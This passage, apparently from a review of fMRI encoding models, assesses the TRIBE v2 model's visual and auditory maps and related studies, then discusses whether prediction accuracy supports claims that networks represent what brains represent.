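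Strawa set down four hypotheses before running TRIBE v2. The predicted responses should lack a map of polar angle (the direction of a point from the centre of gaze), because the model averages its video features over the picture. They might show something like a map of eccentricity (the distance from the centre of gaze), because a larger ring changes even the averaged features. Moving dots should activate MT+, since V-JEPA 2 is a video network. Strawa left open whether a tone map would appear, because TRIBE v2 does not average its audio features over frequency, but most of the sound in its training data was speech and film soundtrack.

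The stimuli were the ones that laboratories use to find these maps in people: rotating checkerboard wedges, expanding and contracting rings, flicker in one half of the screen, moving and still dots, and sweeps of tones across five octaves. For each vertex in the early visual areas, Strawa fitted the position and size of the patch of screen that best explained the predicted responses. For each auditory vertex, Strawa fitted a preferred frequency. Strawa then compared the results with published atlases of the human brain.

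If such a procedure finds no map, the procedure itself may be at fault, so Strawa first applied it to a stand-in model with known properties. In one mode, the positive control, the stand-in contained maps of the visual field and of tone frequency. In the other, the negative control, its visual vertices responded only to properties of the whole image, such as the area of the checkerboard, and its auditory vertices only to whether a sound was playing. The negative control imitates what TRIBE v2 should produce if it has no maps.

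| Test | Stand-in with maps | Stand-in without maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 preference for the opposite half of the visual field (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Polar angle, correlation with atlas | 0.997 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Vertices with a preferred position on the correct side | 100% | 52–57% | 61% |
| Eccentricity, correlation with atlas | 0.99 | 0.01–0.12 | −0.13 |
| Share of wedge response that comes once per rotation | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
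| Frequency gradient along A1 (correlation) | −0.99 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Spread of preferred frequencies (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| MT+ preference for moving dots (effect size) | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.31 |

TRIBE v2 always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no noise to test these numbers against. Strawa instead rotated each map at random over the cortical surface and checked whether the map matched the anatomy better in its true position than in the rotated ones. In the main run, only the motion result passed this test.

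The polar-angle map was still missing when Strawa changed the width of the wedge, the size of the display and the soundtrack. The eccentricity result, however, varied with the stimulus. The correlation with the atlas was −0.13 with the standard rings, 0.47 with rings of constant area, and 0.44 and 0.76 when the display spanned 5 and 20 degrees instead of 10. The 20-degree result alone would have looked like a convincing map. Strawa attributes these correlations to properties of the whole image that change with the rings, though the controls don't identify which ones.

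One row of the table matches neither stand-in. A vertex that responds to the wedge's position on the screen responds once per rotation, while one that responds to its orientation responds twice, because a wedge pointing up has the same orientation as one pointing down. TRIBE v2's responses came mostly once per rotation, even more so than in the stand-in with maps, so its features may retain some information about the wedge's position despite the averaging. But a map requires different vertices to prefer different positions. If all of early visual cortex became more active whenever the wedge was in the lower half of the screen, for example, the response would come once per rotation without any map.

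Spatial averaging is a convincing explanation for the missing visual map, although Strawa inferred it from the published design and didn't refit the model with the layout intact. Even a refitted model might not produce a map from ordinary films, because viewers who move their eyes freely bring different parts of the screen to the same part of the visual field. An object's position on the screen is therefore a poor guide to which part of V1 responds to it.

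The averaging can't explain the missing tone map. TRIBE v2 predicts clear responses to the tones, and its predicted A1 activity drops during silence. But almost all the auditory vertices preferred nearly the same frequency, with the middle half of the preferred frequencies spanning 0.14 octaves, less than two semitones. Tones of equal loudness also produced no gradient. Strawa suggests three possible causes: the mix of sounds in the training data, the features from Wav2Vec-BERT, and how the fitted part of the model combines those features. At this resolution A1 has only about 45 vertices, which makes a fine gradient hard to detect. The procedure did recover the stand-in's map at the same resolution, but that map was easy to detect because it was strong and ran along the axis that Strawa tested.

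The 1 per cent of vertices with the strongest preference for moving dots number about 205. Of these, about 45 (22 per cent) lie in MT+, which has only about 86 vertices, or 0.42 per cent of the cortex. That is more than fifty times the number expected by chance. The other 160 lie elsewhere, so the predicted response is centred on the right place but not confined to it. The share in MT+ halved, to 10.7 per cent, when Strawa removed the soundtrack from the videos, which is odd because the soundtrack was silent.

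Strawa concludes that TRIBE v2 can support experiments about what a stimulus is, but not about where it is. This distinction fits vision better than hearing, because a tone's frequency is a property of the sound, not a location. Dividing the results by spatial scale may work better, since TRIBE v2 predicts which area responds to faces, words or motion, but not how responses are arranged within an area. The localizer comparison could not have revealed this limitation because it used parcel averages. However, scale doesn't explain why TRIBE v2 lacks each hemisphere's preference for the opposite half of the visual field, which would show up even in parcel averages.

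### Photographs and charts

Still photographs are very different from the data TRIBE v2 learned from. In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues (2026) point out that all its training videos contained natural motion. They tested its predictions for photographs by using them to train decoders, which work backwards from brain activity to a description of the picture. The decoders had to place the right photograph among their ten best guesses for real fMRI recordings. Decoders trained only on predicted responses performed at chance on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has 1,000 test photographs, and slightly above chance on BOLD5000, which has 112.

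This test is much harder than a localizer, which only has to separate faces from places. It also puts TRIBE v2 at a disadvantage, because the model predicts a typical person's responses and each decoder had to work on one individual's recordings. Adding the predicted responses to real recordings did raise accuracy, by up to 68 per cent when real data were scarce. The predicted responses therefore contain some information about the content of individual pictures, but a decoder needs real data to make good use of it.

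In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) tried to reproduce a published experiment on reading charts. In 2018, Walden and colleagues had scanned 20 people who answered questions about data drawn as either bubble charts or three-dimensional surfaces. Nasirzadeh Orang and While gave TRIBE v2 the original charts, 60 pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale, as silent three-second videos. For each pair, they subtracted the predicted response to the bubble chart from the predicted response to the surface chart. They compared only the direction of the differences with the original results, because the model makes one fixed prediction for each chart and so lacks the variation among people that the original statistics were based on.

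The direction matched in 11 of the 14 cortical clusters that Walden and colleagues had reported. If each direction were a coin toss, 11 or more matches would occur about 3 per cent of the time. The agreement is probably not due to chance, although neighbouring clusters are not independent.

Most of the agreement is in visual areas. The predicted differences were at most 0.021 in frontal regions, compared with up to 0.142 in visual regions. This may be because TRIBE v2 received only the charts, without the questions, while the participants also had to read, remember and choose an answer. In the left superior parietal lobule, people responded more strongly to bubble charts, but TRIBE v2 predicted the reverse. The missing questions are less likely to explain this mismatch, because the region belongs to a part of the brain involved in spatial processing.

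The study shows that TRIBE v2 usually predicts which of two kinds of picture will activate an area more, but the study doesn't test whether the predicted size or exact location of the difference is right. Surface charts are large shaded shapes and bubble charts are scattered discs, so a model of contrast and edges alone might make many of the same predictions. Testing such a model on the same pictures would show how much TRIBE v2 improves on it.

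### Predicting behaviour from predicted responses

Some studies have found that measured brain activity forecasts how audiences behave, for instance which songs become popular. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, tested whether predicted activity can do the same. They ran the model on the first minute of 48 popular YouTube videos and compared the output with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows the moments that viewers return to most. They reduced the predictions for all $V$ vertices to one number per second:

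$$e_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\hat{y}_v(t)^2}$$

This number is high when the video drives the predicted activity far from its average, in any direction. Because viewers often replay openings, Sahu and Pandey removed a smooth trend over time from both series before correlating them. The average correlation was 0.058, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. Loudness alone gave a similar correlation, 0.040. Separate readouts for visual, auditory, frontal and other networks were also close to zero. A correlation above about 0.14 is unlikely given these data, but one below 0.1 is still possible.

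Sahu and Pandey fitted a ridge regression from the predicted responses across the whole cortex to the replay graph. On videos left out of the fitting, it scored 0.47, the same as a control that ignored the cortex and predicted the average graph of the other videos. After a more flexible correction for time, the regression's score fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched unrelated videos just as well (0.15). The regression had learned the typical shape of a replay graph, much as an encoding model can learn the typical drift of a scanning run.

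The test assumes that the predictions are accurate for YouTube videos, that cortical activity is related to replaying, and that the single number captures this relation. Nobody scanned people watching these videos, so we can't tell from the null result which assumption failed. The output that Sahu and Pandey used also leaves out the nucleus accumbens, a subcortical reward region that figures in much of the earlier forecasting work. People also replay moments for reasons unrelated to engagement, such as chapter markers. The study is a good reason not to use TRIBE v2 to measure engagement, but weak evidence about how well it models the cortex.

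Sahu and Pandey also tested how similarly different viewers respond at each moment, which tracks audience preferences in real recordings. The released model predicts only an average person, so they fitted separate models for the four Algonauts participants and compared their predictions. Agreement between the four models did not track replays either (−0.04). Real viewers' responses probably diverge when their attention wanders, but this test cannot capture that because all four models always receive the whole video. Their predictions can differ only because their weights differ.

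Predictions have done better on a simpler kind of behaviour. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who had each arranged 100 photographs so that similar ones lay close together. For each person, the team correlated these judgements with the similarity of the brain responses to the same photographs. The correlation was 0.146 for measured responses and 0.198 for responses predicted by an encoding model fitted to that person, probably because the predictions contain less noise. However, the models did not capture how judgements differ between people. People with similar judgements did not tend to have similar predicted responses until the team retrained the models using each person's own judgements.

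### Comparing a model with more than one region

Controlled stimuli require new predictions and a study to compare them with. Several groups have instead found ways to get more out of existing recordings. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, use the fact that each visual area has a characteristic relation to all the others. One person's V1 activity resembles another person's V1 activity closely and their higher visual areas less closely. A good model of V1 should show the same profile. If $M(\phi, \psi_r)$ measures how well features $\phi$ match region $r$, the alignment pattern is the list

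$$\alpha(\phi) = \big[M(\phi,\psi_1),\, M(\phi,\psi_2),\, \ldots,\, M(\phi,\psi_N)\big]$$

The researchers compute this list for a network layer and for another person's V1, then correlate the two lists. In the following made-up example, two networks tie on V1 itself.

| Source of the features | V1 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the V1 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |
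| Network 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.997 |
| Network 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 |

Höfling and colleagues applied the test to 47 image and video networks, using fMRI responses to three-second clips from the BOLD Moments dataset. The V-JEPA 2 networks came first overall on the usual scores, but in most regions several very different networks did not differ significantly from the best one. The alignment patterns of real brains were consistent across the ten participants and differed between regions. No network reproduced these patterns as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2 matched them poorly in most regions, and it was excluded from most regions when networks had to do well on both measures.

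V-JEPA 2 supplies TRIBE's video features. With regression, these features predict V1 and higher visual areas about equally well, which may explain both the network's high scores and its failure here. Predicting them equally well is useful for modelling the whole visual cortex, but it means that no single layer behaves like V1. The alignment pattern penalises a layer for containing information that an area lacks, which an ordinary encoding score hardly does.

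### Recovery profiles

The patterns that Nakamura and colleagues extracted from repeated viewings, described earlier, allow a finer comparison within one region. Let $u_j$ be the $j$-th of these patterns, and let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular directions that span the patterns a network's predictions can form. The share of $u_j$ that the predictions recover is

$$c_j = \lVert Q^\top u_j\rVert^2$$

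which is 1 if the predictions can produce the whole pattern and 0 if they never vary in that direction. The recovery profile averages these shares over the leading patterns, giving more weight to the more reproducible ones.

The researchers compared 29 pairs of networks, each with a pretrained and an untrained network that had the same architecture and prediction accuracies within 0.01 of each other. As a baseline, they computed how much the profiles of two human brains differ when both predict a third person's responses about equally well. In 23 of the 29 pairs, the networks' profiles differed more than those of 90 per cent of the human pairs. In 21 of those 23, the pretrained network recovered more. The profile can therefore distinguish networks with nearly equal encoding scores.

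However, $c_j$ only measures whether predictions vary along a pattern, not whether they do so at the right moments. The method also needs repeated viewings, and the study covered only still images and early to intermediate visual areas. Some of the Courtois NeuroMod films have just two viewings, so each half of the data would be a single noisy viewing.

### Metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for stimuli that a network can't tell apart. They began with a natural image $x_0$ and a second image $x$ made of random noise. They then adjusted the noise step by step, leaving the network unchanged, to make its activations $f_l$ at stage $l$ match those for the natural image:

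$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert f_l(x) - f_l(x_0)\rVert$$

A model metamer is an image generated to produce the same activations as another image at stage $l$ of a network. Because every later stage depends only on stage $l$, the network also gives the two images the same label. If the network and people are insensitive to the same differences, people should recognise the metamer too.

People usually did not recognise a network's metamers, which are stimuli generated to produce nearly the same activations at one stage of the network as a natural image or sound. When people sorted metamers of five object-recognition networks into 16 categories, their accuracy fell with the depth of the stage and was near chance for the last stages. Many of these metamers look like noise. Accuracy also fell with depth for two speech-recognition networks, where people had to identify a spoken word from 793 options.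 Metamers of networks trained without labels were no easier to recognise. Training on images altered to fool the network made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

When Feather and colleagues ran the first experiment, the five visual networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark of how well networks predict neural responses in the visual system. Even highly ranked networks therefore failed this test. Metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other networks to recognise. Much of the problem therefore comes from quirks of each network rather than from something all artificial networks share.

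It is reasonable to set aside metamers as bizarre images if the only goal is to predict responses to film. But metamers can also arise from quite ordinary material, such as Strawa's flickering checkerboards. TRIBE v2 predicts nearly the same V1 response to a pattern on the left of the screen as to the same pattern on the right, though anyone can see the difference. Researchers could look for such cases systematically by adjusting two clips until TRIBE v2 predicts the same response to both, and then scanning people as they watch them.

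### The NeuroAI Turing Test

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes requiring a model to match both behaviour and internal representations, up to the limit set by the measurements. When Höfling and colleagues apply this requirement to representations, a model passes if it resembles one person's brain as closely as another person's brain does.

The similarity between two people's responses is a low benchmark, because one person's recording is a noisy predictor of another's. In Höfling and colleagues' regressions, the best networks equalled or exceeded that similarity in almost every region, although the same networks failed to reproduce the alignment patterns. Averaging the recordings of the nine other participants gives a substantially higher benchmark.

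TRIBE v2 passes a similarly weak test. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared its predictions with the average response of groups of people whose data were not used to train it. The predictions correlated with the group average more strongly than most individual members' recordings did. On the least noisy recordings, the correlation was near 0.4, twice that of the median person. Yet the predictions contain no map of polar angle, a basic feature of human visual cortex.

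## From accuracy to representation: the inference and its critics

People who disagree about whether a model such as TRIBE v2 represents what the brain represents often mean different things by "represents". An encoding score is much stronger evidence for the claim in some of these senses than in others.

### Three claims about representation

The number twenty is 20 in decimal and 10100 in binary. Both numerals carry the same information, since anyone can convert one into the other, but they arrange it differently. The zero at the end of the decimal numeral shows at once that the number is divisible by ten, and the two zeros at the end of the binary one show that it is divisible by four. How people use a number is a separate matter, since cashiers add up prices but nobody adds up the numbers on football shirts.

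The claim that a network represents what a brain region represents can mean that one can read the same information out of both, that both arrange it in the same format, or that both use it in the same way.

A score reliably above zero on unseen film supports the claim about information. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, point out that if a set of features predicts a region's activity, then it must be possible to decode something about those features from the activity. The amount is small. If the predicted and measured signals are jointly normal and correlate at $r$, one brain image carries

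$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r^2)$$

bits of information about the prediction. For TRIBE's average score of 0.31 this is about 0.07 bits, so a typical parcel needs at least 14 images, or 20 seconds of film, to settle one yes-or-no question. The information also concerns one particular mixture of features. Because faces, voices and familiar rooms occur together in films, the score alone doesn't reveal which of them the parcel follows.

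The linearity of the map matters for the claim about format. Naselaris and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose activity differs between pictures of faces and pictures of houses. A powerful enough nonlinear classifier could tell the two apart from that activity, but it would be wrong to conclude that the retina represents faces and houses explicitly. Restricting the map to a weighted sum is meant to prevent this mistake. A high linear score therefore suggests that the network makes explicit whatever the region responds to, though the network may also make explicit many things that the region doesn't respond to.

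A linear model can predict one representation well from another even when their formats differ. The simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* used the numbers from 0 to 99,999, with their five decimal digits as the features and their 17 binary digits as the "voxels". The researchers fitted a linear regression to 90 per cent of the numbers and predicted the binary patterns of the rest. On average, the correct pattern ranked at the 70th percentile of similarity to the prediction, compared with the 50th expected from guessing.

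The highest binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so a weighted sum of decimal digits correlates with it at about 0.82. The lowest binary digit only marks whether the number is odd, and the correlation is about 0.17. A researcher who found a voxel with a score of 0.82 might well report that it encodes decimal digits, though by construction it encodes a binary digit. The prediction succeeds because the two codes are systematically related, and it rules out only an arbitrary relation between them.

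An encoding score provides almost no evidence that the brain uses the information in a region's responses. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. They describe an fMRI experiment by Williams and colleagues in which people judged the category of shapes. The category could be decoded from early visual cortex whether or not people answered correctly, but from a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, only when they answered correctly. Their answers apparently didn't depend on the information in early visual cortex.

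### The inference, premise by premise

The step from accuracy to representation usually has this form:

1. If the network computed as the brain does, its features would predict the brain's responses well.
2. The features predict the responses well.
3. Therefore the network computes as the brain does.

The first premise is plausible but needs several further assumptions. Suppose a network contained a perfect copy of V1, including its map of the visual field. It would still score poorly in V1 if researchers averaged its activations over the picture, as the TRIBE recipe does. The wrong layer, too short a time window or too little film could also produce a low score. A low score therefore doesn't refute the claim that a network computes as the brain does, because the fault may lie in one of the other steps.

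The second premise needs a standard for "well". By the rough estimates given earlier, TRIBE accounts for between 29 and 49 per cent of the explainable variance in *Friends*, so its predictions miss at least half of what the series reliably evokes. What the model is tested on also matters. The easiest test is predicting new recordings of a film used for fitting. Predicting a new episode of the same series is harder, and predicting a silent film after fitting to a sitcom is harder still. Each harder test rules out some ways of scoring well by accident.

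The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, identify this error as affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that it rained because the street is wet, when something else could have made it wet.

Guest and Martin infer that no researcher really believes that a model must do what humans do if it correlates with brain data, though much of the literature reads as if they did. That premise would make the inference from correlation to shared computation valid, but it also implies that a model which does not do what humans do cannot correlate with the data. Image networks make bizarre mistakes on adversarial images, which are altered to fool them. Researchers respond that the network needs better training, not that the correlations were never there. Guest and Martin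 infer that the defensible premise is the converse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with the data.

Their illustration is a pair of clocks that look the same and show the same time. One runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, so studying the inside of one gives no information about the inside of the other. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same outward behaviour. An argument by analogy fails for the same reason. Both clocks tell the time and the clockwork one needs winding, but it doesn't follow that the digital one does. The different networks with nearly equal scores, described earlier, are a practical example of the same problem.

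Guest and Martin translate published sentences into logic, and some of those sentences make weaker claims than the logical version. They acknowledge that a word like "may" makes the argument probabilistic, but doubt that it always prevents readers from drawing the stronger conclusion. They accept that networks are useful models of the brain, but object to treating a correlation as if it established the mechanism.

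### Arguing to the best explanation

One reply is that science rarely proceeds by deduction. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash and a fever is also affirming the consequent, and is often right, because measles explains the symptoms better than the alternatives do. Guest and Martin accept that this kind of reasoning, called abduction or inference to the best explanation, has the same logical form as the fallacy. Comparison with other explanations is what justifies it.

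Probability makes the comparison explicit. Let $Q$ be the hypothesis that the network computes as the region does, $R$ a rival, and $E$ the high score. Then

$$\frac{P(Q\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid Q)}{P(E\mid R)}\times\frac{P(Q)}{P(R)}$$

The score favours $Q$ only to the extent that it is more probable under $Q$ than under $R$. Suppose, for illustration, that a network which computes as the region does would reach a certain score 90 per cent of the time, and that one which doesn't would reach it 60 per cent of the time. The score then multiplies the odds by 1.5, so an initial probability of 10 per cent rises to 14. A further test that the first kind of network passes 90 per cent of the time and the second kind 10 per cent would multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability to 60 per cent. Even a modest test can therefore provide much stronger evidence than a high score if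 the two kinds of network differ more in how often they pass it.

Other possible explanations for a film model's accuracy include the confounds described earlier, such as the pace of speech and slow drift in the scanner. Another is that a network's features are so varied that some combination of them would match almost any response. A single model's score can't rule out any of these. Comparing many models helps more, if the comparison includes rivals that someone takes seriously.

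Guest and Martin raise a harder problem, which is that the best available explanation may still be a bad one. Abduction requires good candidates to choose from, and they suspect that the field may not have them yet. This worry applies with some force to fMRI studies that use films, because nobody designed V-JEPA 2 or Llama as a theory of the brain. The network that predicts best in a comparison is only the best of those that companies happened to release. Guest and Martin also warn against explanations that are true but uninformative, such as the claim that the brain, like a deep network, transforms its input nonlinearly.

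In a study of language models, Jia calls any reproducible association between a model and the brain a "correspondence" and reserves "alignment" for those that pass all six of a set of conditions. These include beating the controls, matching the pattern of similarities between brains and replicating across recordings. A very high score can't compensate for failing one of them. Jia acknowledges that this rule makes true matches easier to miss. If a true match passed each condition 80 per cent of the time, independently, it would pass all six only 26 per cent of the time. Failing Jia's test is therefore weaker evidence against a model than passing it would be in its favour.

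### What the developers of the method claimed

Early methodological papers were more careful than many later summaries of them. Naselaris and colleagues, from the Berkeley group whose tutorials appeared earlier, compared encoding models with decoding models, which predict the stimulus from brain activity. They asked which of five common questions each kind can answer.

| Question about a brain region | Encoding model | Decoding model |
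|---|---|---|
| Does it contain information about certain features? | Yes | Yes |
| Does behaviour depend on that information? | Only with a further model linking activity to behaviour | Can compare its output with behaviour directly |
| Does it contain more of that information than other regions? | Yes | Yes |
| Which of several feature sets does it prefer? | Yes | Difficult |
| What is the complete set of features it represents? | In principle | No |

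The fourth answer rests on the practical point that every encoding model predicts brain activity, so a researcher can compare a model of edges with a model of scene categories on one scale. A decoder of edges and a decoder of categories have different outputs and need different measures of accuracy.

The fifth answer claims too much. A model that explained all the variance that isn't noise would completely predict the region's responses to films of the kind tested, but it would not show which features the brain uses. Naselaris and colleagues argue that such a model's features must be the complete list, because they leave nothing for other features to explain. But two different lists can both explain all of this variance if one is a linear mixture of the other, as with the networks described earlier that recombined the same speech and movement signals.

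Ritchie and colleagues criticize the corresponding inference for decoding, which they call the decoder's dictum. It holds that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. Their criticism also applies to encoding models, because if an encoding model succeeds, some decoding would succeed too.

The critics' main evidence comes from regions that neuroscientists already understand well. Most neurons in the motion area MT+ respond to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet one fMRI study decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and 65 per cent from MT+, probably because of a large-scale bias in V1's responses that has little to do with how its neurons encode motion. Decoding can also miss information that neurons strongly represent. In macaques, individual neurons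 in the anterior face patches strongly represent whose face the animal sees, but researchers who scanned the same areas with fMRI could not decode it.

Many researchers defend linear classifiers as conservative because a single neuron could compute the same weighted sum. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier can be biologically plausible and still greedy, meaning that it will use any difference it can find between conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. A ridge regression with tens of thousands of features is at least as greedy. Linking the decoded information to behaviour helps, but they don't think it is sufficient, because a region can carry a signal that accompanies the one driving behaviour but doesn't contribute to behaviour itself. They remain optimistic about decoding as one line of evidence among several.

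### The dispute over vision models

In 2023 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, a long critique by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, together with many replies. The critique examined why people often describe deep networks as the best models of biological vision. The usual reasons are that networks classify photographs more accurately than other models and better predict both brain responses and people's classification errors.

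They object to the third reason because the brain datasets don't test which features produce the good predictions, so a network may score well while having little in common with human vision. They also argue that networks fail to account for most findings from psychological experiments on vision. For example, a network might recognise objects by texture where people rely on shape. The two strategies usually give the same answer on photographs of ordinary objects, so benchmarks built from such photographs can't distinguish them.

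A group including Schrimpf, a creator of Brain-Score, replied that Bowers and colleagues reject the leading models without offering alternatives and avoid the public benchmarks that would let others compare models. This is a fair complaint about method, since shared benchmarks make it harder to report only the favourable tests. But the reply defends the claim that networks are ahead of other models, while the critique mostly concerns whether networks see as people do. Both sides can be right, because a model can rank first when every candidate is poor, which is Guest and Martin's worry.

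Other replies conceded more. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) agree that some claims about "best models" are exaggerated, but they find the critique too gloomy, because networks improve quickly and today's limitations often disappear. They think a good model should work directly from images and should both explain and predict, without sacrificing one aim to the other. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that networks often miss known constraints on perception. They would keep deep learning but train networks on tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions.

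Among the replies, Wichmann and colleagues expect progress to remove the limitations, whereas *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) reports that the gap between human and network strategies is widening as networks become larger and more accurate. If that trend holds, better networks won't become better models of vision without different training. The trend is also a reason to doubt that film models will come to resemble the brain simply by using features from stronger networks.

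The exchange concerned only object recognition in still images. Films address one of Summerfield and Thompson's points better than still images do, because following an episode requires understanding scenes, although a person lying in a scanner prepares hardly any actions. Films are probably worse on Bowers and colleagues' point, because an experimenter who photographs objects can make new pictures that separate shape from texture, but cannot control what occurs together in *Friends*.

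### The case for putting prediction first

d'Ascoli and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view to Bowers and colleagues. As noted earlier, they would take scientific insight from the model that predicts best, and they say that first place in the Algonauts challenge gives their approach scientific credit.

A model that predicts a region badly must be wrong or incomplete about what drives it, so a detailed interpretation of that model may be an interpretation of its errors. Public competition also guards against wishful thinking, because the organisers hold the test data. Prediction accuracy can therefore serve as an entry requirement for interpretation, but it works less well as a ranking, since it also depends on things that have no bearing on how the brain works. TRIBE beat the runner-up by 0.005 and averaged a thousand models to do so. Averaging more copies of a model can raise its score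 without improving its account of the brain. We would probably learn more about MT from a model based only on motion that scored 0.30 there than from a mixture of three networks that scored 0.35.

The TRIBE papers also differ on how similar deep networks and brains are. The first calls it "likely incorrect" to assume that their representations are linearly equivalent, and cites this as a reason for replacing ridge regression with a transformer. It adds that multimodal networks may combine their inputs very differently from the brain. The second, on TRIBE v2, opens by describing a "striking convergence" between deep networks and the representational geometry of the primate brain that makes it possible to predict brain responses with a linear transformation.

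These statements are compatible if the resemblance is real but partial. Together, though, they weaken the case for drawing conclusions about format from TRIBE's score. If the transformer's extra accuracy comes from nonlinear processing, the frozen networks did not already have the information in the brain's format. If it comes only from a longer time window, which is possible for the reasons given earlier, we can't tell whether they did. In either case, the high score is a result of the whole system, including a large transformer fitted to brain data, and not of V-JEPA 2 or Llama alone.

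In the TRIBE v2 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues also require more of a model than accuracy. It should cover many experimental conditions, predict at least as well as specialised models, generalise to new conditions and be open to interpretation. Their tests with classic localizers address generalisation and are better evidence about representation than the team's competition result.

### The comparison with linear probes

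Researchers study artificial networks with linear probes, which closely resemble encoding models. They record a network's activations for many inputs and train a linear classifier to predict some property of the input from them, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the property in a linearly readable form, but this does not show that the network uses it.

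A very small network shows the difference. Let its activations be $h = (h_1, h_2)$, where $h_1$ tracks the subject of a sentence and $h_2$ its tense, and let the output be $u\cdot h$ with $u = (1, 0)$. A probe with weights $p = (0, 1)$ reads the tense perfectly. But changing the activations by any amount $\delta$ along the probe's direction gives

$$u\cdot(h+\delta p) = u\cdot h + \delta\,(u\cdot p) = u\cdot h$$

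so the output stays the same. The network carries the tense and never uses it. In a real network the tense might be left over from an earlier step, or might simply accompany something the network does use.

An encoding model can predict brain responses accurately without showing that the network or the brain uses the information involved. The regression finds a direction in the network's activations that predicts a parcel's response, but the network may not use that direction. Other brain areas may not use the parcel's signal either, and they certainly don't receive the fMRI average over the parcel.

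Researchers can test whether an artificial network uses a direction by deleting or altering it and checking whether the output changes. They cannot do the same to a parcel with fMRI, which only records activity. The nearest substitute for film researchers is Sexton and Love's experiment, described earlier, in which they replaced a network layer's activations with mapped brain activity and checked whether the network could still name the object. This comes closer to testing use than any correlation does, but it tests whether the network can use the information in the brain activity, not whether the brain does.

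Jia tried a different substitute, removing a candidate mechanism from a language model's features and measuring how far the prediction of brain activity fell. It fell in 2,710 of 4,320 comparisons. A stricter check compared two mechanisms and required that removing each one worsen prediction only for the brain signals that matched it. One of 300 such checks passed, about what chance could produce. Since the same models had already failed Jia's basic tests of prediction, these results give little indication of what the method would find in film data. Jia also states that removing something from a model's features is not an intervention on the brain.

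### Uses that survive the criticism

Several uses of encoding models don't need the disputed inference. The most secure is locating where the film drives the signal. If drift and leakage are ruled out, a score above chance on unseen film shows that a parcel's activity depends on something in the film, however the network works. A low score is harder to interpret, because the features may lack what the parcel responds to, or fMRI may not detect the response, as with face identity in the macaque.

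Comparisons between feature sets also remain valid as claims about relative fit. Naselaris and colleagues describe a study of photographs in which a model based on edges and a model based on scene categories predicted responses about equally well overall, but the edge model did best in early visual areas and the category model in later ones. Such a comparison is useful even if neither model is literally correct, because it narrows down what each area's responses depend on. Both feature sets must be tested with the same recordings and the same kind of map, with layers chosen on separate data. The result holds for the stimuli tested, and a film in which the two sets of features are correlated can't separate them.

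Of the uses for these models, planning experiments depends least on the theory being right. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest piloting film studies on TRIBE v2 because it predicts a group's average response well. A researcher with forty candidate clips could run them all through the model and scan people with only the few predicted to drive the region of interest. A mistaken prediction would waste some scanner time, but the new recordings would expose it. The suggestion is sensible for studying which areas respond to which kinds of content, but not for questions about position on the screen, where the model is known to fail.

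The same approach can help with networks that score alike. If models $A$ and $B$ tie on ordinary film, a researcher can search a large library for the clips $s$ on which their standardised predictions for a parcel differ most:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s}\; \sum_{t}\big(\hat{y}_A(s,t)-\hat{y}_B(s,t)\big)^2$$

When the two models' standardized predictions for a film correlate at 0.95, the difference between them has a variance of 0.1. On clips where the predictions are uncorrelated, the variance is 2, so each minute of scanning is far more likely to show which model is wrong. The new recordings could also show that both are wrong.
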